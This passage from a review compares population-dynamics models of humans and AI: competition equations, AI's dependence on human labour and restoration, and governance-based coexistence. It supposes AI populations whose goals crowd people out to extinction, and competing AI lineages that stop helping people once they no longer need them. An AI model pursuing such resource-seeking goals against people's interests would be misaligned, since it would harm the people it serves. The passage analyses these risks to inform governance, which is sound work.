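The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI's goals would keep requiring more of the resources people need. Barnett's argument is stronger against the risk of deliberate attack than against the risk of competition for resources. Even if each AI instance harmed people less than another person would, a large enough AI population could still drive people to extinction, as happens in the competition equations when harm is weak and the AI growth rate is 3.

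### Dependence, numbers and speed

The three models differ in what AI needs from people and in what numbers and speed can change:

| Model | What AI needs from people | Whose starting numbers matter | Effect of greater AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley and Tanaka | Nothing; people only cause losses | AI's | Faster growth or decline, and a lower threshold if losses per interval fall |
| Lo and Zhao | Restoration after failures | Both populations' | Less time for human growth to make helping worthwhile |
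| Mohseni | Labour, institutions and infrastructure | Only those of rival kinds of AI | None on whether a good bargain is possible |

The models also differ on how long dependence protects people. In the examples above, Mohseni's bargain can work until AI is 80% as productive without people as with them, whereas Lo and Zhao's incentive to help people disappears once AI's own ability to recover is about 20% of what people provide. These percentages measure different things, but the models also assume AI behaves differently. Mohseni treats AI as one party that compensates people for what it needs. Lo and Zhao model many competing lineages, each of which helps people only as far as helping gives it an advantage over the others. AI as a whole might therefore gain from keeping people prosperous, while competition eliminates the lineages that do so.

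*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models cooperation under governance and gives conditions under which humans and AI reach the same stable coexistence from any starting point. In its simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination or hold back development. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses population and ecosystem models to derive three indicators for assessing the risks of AI applications, and proposes them as an aid to governance.
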